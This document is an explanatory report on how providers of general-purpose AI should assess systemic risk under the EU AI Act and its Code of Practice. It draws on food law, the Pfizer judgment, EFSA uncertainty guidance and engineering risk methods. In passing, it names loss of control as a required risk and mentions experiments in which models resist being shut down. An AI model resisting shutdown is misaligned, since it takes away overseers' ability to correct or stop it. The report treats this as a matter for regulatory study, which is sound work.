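# Scientific Risk Assessment for General-Purpose AI under EU Regulation

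## What does EU law require providers of general-purpose AI to assess?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. One chapter deals with general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which other companies can build into many products. Examples include the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. A model's provider is the company or body that develops it and places it on the EU market. Every provider has duties on documentation and copyright, and providers of the most capable models must also assess and mitigate "systemic risks". The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Its Safety and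 Security chapter (here "the Code") covers systemic risk.

Assessing a risk means using evidence, and methods that other people can check, to estimate how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Regulators have long expected this of the makers of chemicals, medicines and machines. The risks of AI models are harder to assess because many of the harms are rare or have never happened, and those that do happen tend to have several causes.

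### Risk and its parts

*Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines risk in point (2) by two things taken together: how probable it is that harm will occur, and how severe the harm would be. Risk analysts use a few more terms, which the example of an icy front step can explain.

Ice on a front step is a hazard, meaning something that could cause harm. Exposure is how many people use the step and how often. If nobody uses it, the ice is still a hazard but poses no risk. Probability is the chance that somebody falls within a stated period, such as one winter, and severity is how bad the fall is, from a bruise to a broken hip. If forty people each cross the step once a day and one crossing in a thousand ends in a fall, the householder should expect a fall about every 25 days. The householder can lower the probability by salting the step, or the exposure by sending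 visitors to the back door.

Even if the householder knows the one-in-a-thousand figure exactly, nobody can tell which visitor will slip. Analysts call this chance variation aleatory uncertainty, and further study of the ice does not remove it. More likely, the householder does not know the figure, which could be one in a hundred or one in ten thousand, depending on what lies under the snow. This lack of knowledge is epistemic uncertainty, and looking under the snow reduces it.

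Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 on market surveillance, an older EU product law, defines risk as the probability of "a hazard causing harm" combined with the degree of severity of that harm, as quoted in ERA's *Risk*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency. The AI Act's definition omits the word "hazard". The nearest term in the Code is "systemic risk source", a factor that might give rise to a systemic risk alone or together with others, such as a model's ability to find software flaws or its tendency to deceive. The Code's list of sources also includes the number of end-users, which corresponds to exposure.

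The Act does not specify how to combine probability and severity. Multiplying them is the obvious method, but it requires numbers, and some of the interests the Act protects are hard to quantify. *Operationalizing 'Risk' as a Legal and Computational Concept under the EU AI Act*, a research project with Carnegie Mellon University, starts from the same problem, that the Act's definition of risk implies quantification while risks to fundamental rights call for a qualitative view.

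### Which models, and which risks

The Act uses two further definitions to limit which models and risks providers must assess. Under Article 3(64), a model has high-impact capabilities if it is at least as capable as the most advanced general-purpose models. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to those capabilities that meets two conditions. It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or society at large. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, from the model into the products and services that others build on it.

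The European Commission's consolidated *Article 51* sets out two ways a model can fall under the systemic-risk rules. A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, as judged with technical tools such as benchmarks. It also qualifies if the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this threshold or learning that it will.

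Training compute is appealing as a measure mainly because it is easy to count. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a figure a hundred times lower, 10^23 operations, as an indicative sign that a model is general-purpose, but describe compute as an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

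The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code were more worried about the threshold. In a statement published with AI Act Documents' *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the Code, they wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. They warned that the threshold might soon fail to single out the most advanced models, citing estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years. The Commission can change the threshold, and must do so when the state of the art requires it. The figure was still 10^25 in the Act's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, a year after the warning.

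Article 51 classifies models by capability, measured in practice largely by the number of operations used to train them, while Article 3(65) defines systemic risk in terms of harm. Read literally, Article 51 classifies one of the world's most advanced models as a model with systemic risk even if its safeguards are so good that it presents none. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) reject this reading and argue that, to be classified this way, a model must both have high-impact capabilities and exhibit systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it.

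Under Recital 112 of the Act's explanatory preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers and regulators should presume that a model over the capability threshold has systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* allows a provider to contest this classification when it notifies the Commission, by arguing that the model lacks high-impact capabilities or presents no systemic risk for other reasons. The Commission then accepts or rejects the argument. The FAQ spells out only the first ground, so it is unclear how much weight the Commission would give an argument based on good safeguards. The operation count determines only whether a provider must carry out an assessment, and doesn't indicate which harms are likely or how severe they would be.

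Which risks providers must assess depends largely on what "specific to" high-impact capabilities means. Hacker and colleagues consider three readings. If a whole category of risk has to be specific to the most advanced models, very little qualifies, because older models can also support cyber-attacks or disinformation campaigns. If the most advanced models only need to have the relevant capability, even if other models have it too, then ordinary text generation counts, and so do the risks of false statements and large-scale discrimination. Under the third reading, which they think prevails although they would have liked a more open rule, a risk is specific if its probability and severity together are significantly higher in the most advanced models than in less advanced ones.

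This reading fits the definition of risk in Article 3(2), and it requires the provider to compare its model with earlier ones. A danger that is high, but about as high with last year's models, would fall outside the definition. Hacker and colleagues regard this as a flaw in the Act, and their view has some merit. Image models well behind the frontier have produced sexualised fakes of real people, and a model can lose its systemic-risk status merely because newer models overtake it, even though its dangers have not changed. Hacker and colleagues also object to the phrase "impact on the Union market", which fits discrimination and environmental damage poorly if "market" means only commerce. They propose reading "market" broadly, as constituted by law and including fundamental rights.

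### The duties in Article 55

AI Act Documents' *Article 55* sets out four duties for the provider of a model covered by these rules. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. It must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyber-attack. These duties still apply if the model is released as open source.

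The duty in Article 55 to assess and mitigate risks covers those from a model's development, its placing on the market and its use, so it starts before the model has customers. The article states the duty in one sentence and prescribes no method.

The Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems depend on a system's intended use, so the assessor knows the setting and the group of people involved. The European Commission's overview *AI Act* lists sorting job applications and scoring exams as examples. A general-purpose model has no single intended use. Its duties also follow a different timetable, as the high-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III now start only on 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

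### What the Code adds

The method comes from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), which sets out commitments that a provider takes on by signing. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

Signing the Code gives providers limited legal protection. Under Article 55(2), they may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard (a European technical standard written at the Commission's request) is published. Only compliance with such a standard brings a presumption of conformity. According to the Code's own statement of objectives, adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The text of Article 55(2) does not support Hacker and colleagues' claim that signatories who abide by the Code enjoy a presumption of conformity.

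The core of the Code is a four-step cycle that signatories must complete at least once before placing a model on the market.

1. Identify the systemic risks. The signatory compiles a list of candidates, examines their nature and sources, and keeps those that meet the Act's definition. For each it writes risk scenarios, described courses of events in which the risk becomes actual harm.
2. Analyse each risk. This involves gathering information that does not depend on the model (past incidents, for example, or forecasts), testing the model, modelling the pathways to harm, and estimating the risk. Monitoring after release feeds into the same analysis.
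3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria fixed in advance, among them measurable levels called risk tiers.
4. If they are not acceptable, add safety or security measures and start again from identification.

The signatory describes the whole procedure in a standing document called the Framework. It must confirm the Framework at least two weeks before the model reaches the market, and it reviews the Framework at least every twelve months after that. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at trigger points it chooses, such as when training reaches a given amount of compute or when user access expands. It need not repeat earlier work that still applies to the model. Where scientific data are insufficient for a complete assessment, the Code invokes the precautionary principle, the rule of EU law that protective measures can be taken without scientific certainty.

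Identification is partly open and partly fixed. The open part starts from five types of risk, one for each interest that Article 3(65) names: public health, public security, safety, fundamental rights and society at large. The signatory has to draw on a long list of examples, from major accidents and damage to privacy to concentration of power. Characteristics such as speed, irreversibility and the ability to set off further risks inform the choice. The fixed part consists of four risks that every signatory must assess, whatever the open search turns up:

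- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) harm: the model enables attacks or accidents, for instance by significantly lowering the barriers for someone who wants to build a weapon.
- Loss of control: people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
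- Harmful manipulation: the model enables the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who take high-stakes decisions.

The definitions of CBRN harm and cyber offence both include "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". This is again a comparison between what an attacker can do with the model and what the same attacker could do without it.

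The four fixed risks do not include discrimination or the production of false information as such. Hacker and colleagues call this a fundamental rights gap and describe the list as a compromise between people who wanted to focus on extreme risks and people who wanted equal attention to harms already occurring. Signatories can still identify such harms in the open search, since the Code's examples explicitly include non-discrimination. But they can then conclude that these harms do not meet the definition of systemic risk, which they cannot do for the four fixed risks.

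### Dates and fines

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The AI Office promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories who had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules, including through fines. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's FAQ.

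In the European Commission's online text, *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the cap for any provider with a turnover above EUR 500 million. Before it can impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It can also fine a provider for withholding information it has requested. It must hear the provider before deciding and, when setting the amount, take into account any commitments the provider has made under the Code.

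## Which principles make a risk assessment scientific in EU law?

The AI Act prescribes no method, so this section starts with food, where EU legislators and courts have worked out most fully what makes a risk assessment scientific. The European Parliament and Council adopted *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002), or General Food Law, after several food crises, including mad cow disease. The regulation created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which gives scientific advice, and set out how that advice should inform EU rules.

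### The four steps of food law

The food law defines risk much as the AI Act does, but explicitly ties it to a hazard, which it defines as an agent in food or a condition of food. It describes risk assessment as a "scientifically based process" of four steps. Methylmercury, a contaminant of large fish such as tuna, illustrates these steps.

1. Hazard identification establishes what could cause harm, and what the harm would be. Methylmercury builds up in fish and can damage the developing brain of an unborn child.
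2. Hazard characterisation establishes how the harm depends on the dose. EFSA's experts relied on studies of children in the Faroe Islands and the Seychelles whose mothers had eaten a lot of seafood. In 2012 they set a tolerable weekly intake of 1.3 micrograms per kilogram of body weight, which includes an allowance for differences between people. For a woman who weighs 60 kilograms, that makes 78 micrograms a week.
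3. Exposure assessment establishes how much people take in. Suppose the tuna she buys contains 0.4 micrograms per gram and she eats it in portions of 150 grams. Each portion gives her 60 micrograms.
4. Risk characterisation puts the dose and the exposure together. One portion a week keeps her below the limit, and two bring her to 120 micrograms, about one and a half times the limit. Harm need not follow, since the limit includes an allowance, but she has less protection than EFSA intended. For a whole population, assessors repeat the calculation with dietary surveys and laboratory measurements of fish.

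Hazard identification is feasible for a model that can find and exploit software flaws. Testers can give the model real or simulated systems and record whether it breaks in, although how well such tests predict real attacks is a separate problem.

Few data exist for hazard characterisation. The closest equivalent to a dose is the model's level of capability, and the assessor would need to know how much more damage attackers do as that level rises. AI research has no counterpart to the Faroese studies, which followed children with different mercury exposures for years. Unlike the relationship between mercury and harm, this one may also be unstable, because attackers switch targets when defenders repair a flaw, and defenders can use the same model to find the flaw first.

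Exposure data are incomplete. A provider that runs the model on its own servers can count accounts and log requests, but it can't count the users who plan an attack, because they hide their purpose. Once it publishes the model's parameters for download, it no longer has even the logs. In risk characterisation, the assessor then has to combine a measured capability with a dose-response relationship and an exposure that are largely guesswork. The assessor can still state a probability and a severity, but much of the estimate will come from expert judgement.

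### Evidence, independence and the line between science and policy

Whatever the hazard, Article 6 of the food law requires risk assessors to use the available scientific evidence and to work in an "independent, objective and transparent manner". The law also defines risk management as a separate process, in which managers weigh the policy options, consult interested parties and choose what to do. They consider the assessment alongside other legitimate factors, which according to the preamble include ethics, tradition and whether inspectors could enforce a control.

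Separating risk assessment from risk management keeps the decision from influencing the estimate. A scientist who must also decide whether to close a fishery has a reason to underestimate the mercury in its fish. Food law gives the two jobs to different institutions, with EFSA advising and the EU's political institutions deciding. Under the Code, a provider does both jobs itself, subject to some outside checks.

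Food law uses "risk analysis" as the umbrella term for risk assessment, management and communication, whereas in ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management, it is one step within risk assessment, between identifying risks and evaluating them against criteria. ISO 31000 therefore treats the comparison with acceptance criteria as part of assessment, while food law leaves the choice of an acceptable level of risk to risk managers. The Code's sequence of identification, analysis, acceptance decision and mitigation corresponds to ISO's identification, analysis, evaluation and treatment.

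### What the court required in Pfizer

The leading judgment on these principles concerns antibiotics in animal feed. Farmers had for years added low doses to feed to make animals grow faster on less food. In December 1998 the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, banned four antibiotics as feed additives. It feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant, that the resistance would pass to people, and that doctors would lose medicines they needed, though nobody had proved the link to resistance in humans. Pfizer, the world's only producer of one of the four, virginiamycin, asked the EU's Court of First Instance to annul the ban, as did Alpharma, which made another, bacitracin zinc. The court dismissed both cases on 11 September 2002.

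The evidence on virginiamycin had gaps similar to those in the cyber example. Segnana (2002) describes the case in *The Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the two judgments. Denmark banned virginiamycin after its veterinary laboratory warned that resistance could extend to a whole class of related drugs. The laboratory conceded that there was no acute threat, because Danish doctors did not yet use those drugs. The EU's Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition found no immediate risk in Denmark and said that a full risk assessment required quantitative evidence of how much resistance passed from livestock to people. Denmark then submitted a study on live rats with new evidence of transfer. The committee replied that the study contained nothing new, but the Council still banned the drug.

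Pfizer and Alpharma argued that the Council had demanded "zero risk" and had followed politics instead of science. The court agreed that zero risk is an impossible standard, since nobody can prove that an additive will never do harm. It held that public authorities can act without conclusive proof, but not on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". The Court of First Instance's parallel judgment, *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), requires that the scientific data available when the authority acts adequately support the existence of the risk, even if they don't fully demonstrate it.

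Before acting, the authority must obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow. Experts carry it out, and their advice must meet the principles of "excellence, independence and transparency". The court judged the evidence by these principles. The committee's remark about the rat study did not count as scientific advice, because the committee had not followed its own rules of procedure and had given no reasons. The discussion among member-state representatives in another committee did not count either, because that body was not independent and did not publish its analysis. The court still upheld the ban because the Council had enough information from other material, including the earlier scientific opinion and Pfizer's own comments.

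The court also upheld the ban on bacitracin zinc, for which there was no committee opinion. Its press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), explains that the institutions already knew enough about other antibiotics of the same class to treat the class as a whole.

An authority may also depart from its experts' conclusions, but Segnana notes that it must explain why, with reasoning at least as scientifically rigorous as the opinion it sets aside. The court linked this freedom to democratic responsibility: "Scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority." The authority therefore decides what level of risk society should accept, and it can weigh how severe the harm would be, whether it is reversible and whether it might appear late.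 Because the court checked only for manifest errors, *Pfizer* regulates how an authority reaches a conclusion much more strictly than the conclusion itself.

The judgment applies to public authorities that restrict a product, not to a provider assessing its own model. It would apply most directly if the European Commission used its power under Article 93 of the AI Act to request that a provider restrict or withdraw a model. For providers, it applies by analogy, as the best available indication of what EU judges regard as scientific.

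By analogy, a risk can pass the *Pfizer* test before it has caused harm. The court accepted laboratory evidence of resistance transfer and inference from similar drugs. A cyber risk backed by tests in which a model breaks into realistic systems would probably pass too. Loss of control is a harder case. Experiments in which models resist being shut down could count as scientific support, but an argument that future models might do so, unsupported by observations, looks much closer to conjecture.

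### Stating what the assessors do not know

*Pfizer* requires experts to give reasons but leaves open how they should express their uncertainty. EFSA has detailed rules for this. Its *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) defines uncertainty broadly, as any limitation in knowledge that affects the range or probability of possible answers to a question. EFSA's assessors must apply the guidance and report, in every assessment, which sources of uncertainty they have found and their combined effect on the conclusion. Decision-makers then decide what to do about the uncertainty.

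The question comes early in the procedure and must be precise enough that somebody could, in principle, find out the true answer. "Will attacks carried out with this model cause more than EUR 100 million of damage in the EU within a year of release?" is precise enough, even though the damage would be difficult to measure, whereas "Is this model dangerous?" is not.

Assessors then express as much of the uncertainty as they can in probabilities, which need not be exact. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, the companion opinion, provides a scale of approximate probabilities adapted from one used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Each verbal term has a numerical range that does not overlap with the others. "Likely", for example, means 66 to 90%. In *BSE risk posed by ruminant collagen and gelatine derived from bones*, an EFSA opinion of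 2024, the experts stated the number first, followed by the words. They modelled how much infectivity gelatine would contain if it came from the bones of one infected animal, then agreed how far uncertainties outside the model should change the result.

Assessors can also calculate with rough probabilities. The *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* gives an example with a contaminated food. The assessors judge that there is less than a 10% chance that the concentration exceeds 10 milligrams per kilogram, and less than a 5% chance that a person eats more than 0.2 kilograms a day. If neither limit is exceeded, the person takes in at most 10 × 0.2 = 2 milligrams a day. Intake can therefore exceed 2 milligrams only if at least one limit is exceeded, and the chance of that is less than 10 + 5 = 15%. This bound holds even if the two uncertainties depend on each other, which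 would be useful for AI models, where the same unknowns tend to affect several parts of an estimate.

When assessors cannot quantify an uncertainty, the guidance requires them to describe it, explain why they could not quantify it and state what they have assumed about it. Their conclusion is then conditional on that assumption. They may not call the uncertainty "minor" or "negligible", because if they know enough to judge its size, they should include it in the probability, at least approximately.

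If a provider can't estimate how much users will improve a model's attack capabilities by adding their own tools, it could still follow EFSA's rule by concluding that the risk is below a certain level provided that such tools add no more than a stated amount. It couldn't simply dismiss the effect as "limited".

EFSA requires assessors to identify every source of uncertainty they can and to state the combined effect on the conclusion. The Code (Samwald et al.) has no such general rule, though it comes close in one place. It requires the Model Report to name the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the provider's justification for accepting the risks would no longer hold, and to explain the provider's assumptions and uncertainties about how others will use the model and build it into systems. A provider can still express its risk estimate as "moderate" without giving a range.

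EFSA found the change easier in some fields than in others. According to EFSA's *New uncertainty approach to make advice ‘more transparent and robust’*, managers of plant health risks said that explicit uncertainty analysis helped them decide. In fields that had not used it before, EFSA mainly learned from the trial how it could adapt the approach. EFSA has standardised procedures for many regulated products, so assessors of those products only need to look for unusual uncertainties. General-purpose AI has few procedures that both assessors and regulators accept, so most assessments would need the fuller uncertainty analysis.

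### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle allows an authority to act when it must decide before the missing data are available. It entered the EU treaties as a principle of environmental policy, and the Court of First Instance confirmed in 2002 that it also covers measures to protect human health in other fields, such as farm policy.

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) set out when and how public bodies should use it. They first need a scientific evaluation. The official summary, EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, adds that they should consider what could happen if they do nothing, and involve all interested parties once the results are available. Any measure they take should meet six conditions, which CORDIS's *Communication on precautionary principle now adopted* quotes from the text:

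- It is proportional to the chosen level of protection.
- It does not discriminate.
- It is consistent with similar measures already in place.
- It rests on an examination of the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting.
- It is open to review as new data appear.
- It can assign responsibility for producing the missing scientific evidence.

The last condition matters for AI because the provider holds most of the data. Article 55 of the AI Act already requires the provider to carry out the assessment, whether or not anyone invokes the precautionary principle. Under the communication, precautionary measures can be as mild as a research project or a recommendation, and doing nothing may sometimes be right.

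Two years later, Article 7 of the food law made the approach binding. If the authority has assessed the available information and identified a possible harmful effect on health, but scientific uncertainty persists, it may adopt provisional measures until more information allows a fuller assessment. The measures must restrict trade no more than the chosen level of protection requires, and the authority must review them within a reasonable time. The European Parliament and Council were this precise because earlier uses of the principle had created barriers to trade in food, which, according to the preamble, called for a uniform basis across the EU.

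The AI Act does not appear to name the precautionary principle in its articles or preamble. The Code introduces it in recital (g), one of its opening statements of principle. Recital (g) cites no provision of the Act, whereas recital (c), on proportionality, cites Article 56(2)(d).

Recital (g) is much narrower than Article 7. It commits signatories to consider trends in adoption and in research and development when they identify risks, but it does not provide for provisional restrictions. For example, if each new generation of models has been better at finding software flaws, the provider should consider where that trend leads, even if its present model is harmless. Elsewhere, the Code forbids signatories to proceed while they judge the risks unacceptable, and it requires them to keep a safety margin that allows for uncertainty.

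A common objection to the precautionary principle is that it can justify opposite actions. A provider that withholds a model with strong cyber skills keeps it from attackers, but also from people who would use it to find and repair flaws. Serious harm can't be ruled out whether the provider releases the model or withholds it. The same problem arises in the antibiotics case, where the additives were said to prevent some animal diseases, so a ban carried risks too. If the principle means "avoid any action that might cause serious harm", it forbids both banning the additives and allowing them.

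Some philosophers make a related but more formal charge. Peterson (2006) argues that the precautionary principle conflicts with other requirements of rational choice and so cannot select one action among several. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, an article in *Risk Analysis*, disputes three of Peterson's premises. One of them is, roughly, that a large enough gain in one respect can always make up for a loss in another, which fails if the values at stake cannot be measured on one scale. If the article is right, Peterson has not shown the principle to be incoherent, but the practical problem of serious possible harm on both sides remains.

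EU law addresses that problem through the conditions it attaches to the principle. An authority must compare the disadvantages of acting with those of not acting, so it can't consider only the dangers of one option. It must choose the least onerous of the suitable measures. The measure is provisional, and the authority can reverse it if new evidence emerges. Article 7 also permits measures without requiring them, so it never imposes incompatible obligations.

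This is a good reply to the charge of contradiction, but it is less help in choosing a measure, because two authorities could follow every condition and still decide differently. The duty to review does favour options that can be undone. A provider can reverse a decision to delay release or limit access to vetted users three months later, but it can't recall copies of the model's parameters after publishing them. The court gave weight to the same consideration when it described antibiotic resistance as "virtually irreversible". Reversibility does not settle the choice, however, since during a delay attackers may exploit flaws that the model would have helped to repair.

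### The Code's recitals and the state of the art

The Code opens with ten recitals, (a) to (j), which set out what signatories "recognise" and guide how to read the commitments and measures. Under recital (i), signatories interpret the Code in light of its purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. If they are unsure how to read its lists of risks, they refer to the AI Act's definitions of risk and systemic risk.

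Under recital (b), signatories assess a model together with the software that others can foreseeably build around it and the computing power available when it runs. Food law similarly judges food under normal conditions of use. Proportionality in recital (c) means that the degree of scrutiny, especially the detail of documentation, should match the risk. In food law, proportionality limits how far a measure can restrict trade. Under recital (j), signatories need to keep relevant records before anything goes wrong, because after an accident these are often scattered or overwritten.

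Recital (a) sets the most demanding standard. Appropriate measures "will often require" at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The Code's measures repeat this standard for model evaluations, risk modelling and risk estimation. The glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice, so a provider can't defend a method merely by showing that its competitors use it. Recital (f) adds some flexibility, because a more efficient method that achieves equal or better safety also counts as advancing the state of the art.

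Because this standard only compares methods with each other, it ensures that a provider uses one of the best available, but in a young field even the best may give a poor estimate. The requirement in *Pfizer* that an assessment be as thorough as possible has a similar weakness, but the court also set a minimum. However uncertain the science, the assessment must enable the authority to determine whether the risk has passed the level it considers acceptable for society. The nearest equivalent in the Code is the provider's duty to justify how its acceptance criteria ensure that the risks are acceptable.

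The Code departs most clearly from the food model on transparency. Signatories give the AI Office unredacted access to their Framework, but recital (d) preserves commercial confidentiality, and outside scientists often see less than the regulator. *Case T-222/23, Arysta Lifescience v. European Food Safety Authority (EFSA)*, a commentary on a 2025 pesticide judgment, cites the view that public scrutiny improves the quality and integrity of an agency's science, and also accepts that transparency must be balanced against other legitimate rights. There is a further reason for confidentiality with AI that mostly doesn't apply to pesticides, because a detailed account of how a model helped testers build a weapon could help others do the same.

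The table sets the principles from food law, *Pfizer* and EFSA against the Code.

| Principle | Food law, *Pfizer* and EFSA | The Code | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk as probability and severity | Article 3(9) | Recital (i), Measure 3.4 | Equivalent |
| Defined scientific steps | Four steps, including dose and exposure | Information, tests, modelling and estimation | Weaker: dose-response and exposure have no steps of their own |
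| Conditions of use | Normal use, Article 14(3) | Foreseeable systems and computing power, recital (b) | Equivalent |
| Quality of evidence and methods | Available evidence; excellence | At least the state of the art, beyond best practice, recital (a) | Stronger wording, but relative to existing methods |
| Independence | Article 6(2); *Pfizer* | No recital; some measures involve external evaluators | Weaker |
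| Objectivity | Article 6(2) | No recital | Absent as a stated principle |
| Transparency | Reasons and published analysis | Reports to the AI Office; confidentiality, recital (d) | Weaker towards the public |
| Separate assessors and decision-makers | Article 3(12); *Pfizer* | The provider does both | Absent |
| Public participation | Open consultation on food law, Article 9 | Value of involving civil society, recital (e) | Weaker |
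| Stated uncertainty | Overall effect on every conclusion, in Benford and colleagues | Assumptions about use; conditions that would undo the justification | Weaker |
| Precaution | Provisional measures, Article 7(1) | Trends count when identifying risks, recital (g) | Narrower |
| Proportionality | Least restrictive measure | Scrutiny in proportion to risk, recital (c) | Present, with a different object |
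| Review | Within a reasonable time, Article 7(2) | Continuous assessment, recital (a); Framework at least yearly | Stronger: fixed interval |

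## How can the probability and severity of harm be calculated?

A provider that signs the Code must estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, but the Code doesn't specify a method. For decades, engineers in nuclear power and aviation have calculated the risk of accidents that had rarely or never happened. Researchers have recently begun to adapt the engineers' methods to AI.

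### Scenarios, probabilities and consequences

Many of these methods build on a definition by Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick in *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). As Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues explain in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), Kaplan and Garrick describe risk by a triplet of a scenario (s), its probability (p) and its consequences (x). The whole risk is the set of all such triplets, {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}.

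An analyst can multiply p by x in each triplet and add up the results to get the expected loss, which is the average yearly loss over many years. Unlike the list of triplets, this single figure does not distinguish a smaller, more likely loss from a larger, less likely one. A 10% chance of losing EUR 10 million in a year and a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing EUR 100 billion both have an expected loss of EUR 1 million. A company could absorb or insure the first loss, while the second would be a national disaster.

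The Code by Samwald and colleagues follows a similar order, with scenarios in Measure 2.2, modelling of the pathways to harm in Measure 3.3 and the estimate in Measure 3.4. The estimate may be in words, for instance in a risk matrix, but the Code's example of a quantitative estimate gives ranges for both the probability ("X-Y%") and the severity ("X-Y EUR damage").

### Event trees and fault trees

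An event tree starts from an initiating event and branches at each point where something can succeed or fail. For example, a hypothetical power station loses its outside electricity supply once in 20 years and then needs at least one of two diesel generators to keep its cooling pumps running. Each generator fails to start one time in 50. The branch on which both fail has a frequency of 1/20 × 1/50 × 1/50 per year, or once in 50,000 years.

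A fault tree works backwards from the unwanted event to its causes, which the analyst joins with AND and OR. For example, the cooling fails if the first generator fails AND the second fails. Each generator fails if its fuel runs out OR its starter battery is flat OR a switch sticks. If causes A and B are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities for an AND and uses P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B) for an OR. Engineers often use an event tree for the sequence of events and a fault tree for the probability at each branch.

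This approach, called probabilistic risk assessment, requires records for the parts but not of the accident itself. Operators test generators regularly, so engineers can count starts and failures across many plants. In aviation, the method supports limits on failures that are too rare to check by observation. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft.

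Multiplying the probabilities is only correct if the failures are independent. Suppose that in one out of ten failures of the first generator, the same cause also stops the second, because both run on the same contaminated fuel. The probability that the second fails after the first has failed then rises from 2% to almost 12%, and total failure becomes about six times as frequent.

The logic of the trees still works for AI models, but the data are mostly missing. Touzet and colleagues sketch an event tree that begins when a company releases a model capable of sophisticated phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving access) without sufficient safeguards. The tree then branches on whether criminals adapt the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the new method, and whether the attackers get into critical infrastructure. No operator has a log of thousands of trials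 for any of these branches.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) gives a further reason why engineering data have no direct counterpart for AI. An analyst can combine the failure rates of a power grid's generators, transformers and breakers, but nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts with failure rates of their own. A model's behaviour also changes with further training and new releases, and it can fail in ways its designers did not foresee.

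### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented figures, 50 criminal groups each make 4 attempts a year to break into companies and extort money from them. An attempt succeeds if the group gets into the network, takes control of important systems, and then steals or encrypts the data before anyone stops it. The probability of each step applies to attackers who have completed the previous one.

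| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 50 | 50 |
| Attempts per group per year | 4 | 6 |
| Step 1: enter the network | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Step 2: take control of systems | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Step 3: steal or encrypt data | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Probability that an attempt succeeds | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Successful attacks per year | 10 | 30 |
| Damage per success | EUR 2 million | EUR 2 million |
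| Expected damage per year | EUR 20 million | EUR 60 million |

The model lets each group make 50% more attempts and doubles the chance of completing the last step. Together these changes triple the expected damage, an uplift of EUR 40 million a year.

The table assumes that every group gets full use of the model. If safeguards keep half of the groups from using it for attacks, those groups together still cause EUR 10 million of damage a year and the others cause EUR 30 million, for a total of EUR 40 million. The Code requires the Model Report to include a similar comparison between the risk with mitigations in place and the risk with the model's capabilities fully brought out.

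### The six-step method

Finding the figures for such a table is the hard part. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) propose a six-step procedure in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. Like Touzet and several co-authors, they work at SaferAI, which specialises in AI risk management.

1. Define the scenarios. The analysts combine types of attacker, target and method of attack. In cyber offence, existing classifications produce 560 combinations. The analysts keep a small number that are realistic, mostly common in the past, and likely to change with AI.
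2. Choose the parameters. For deliberate misuse these are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success at each step, and the damage per success. Finer steps are easier to estimate, but they omit routes that an expert would have allowed for in a judgement of the whole.
3. Estimate the baseline, which is the value of each parameter without AI. Murray and colleagues use past frequencies, case studies and incident reports, and an expert in the field reviews every scenario.
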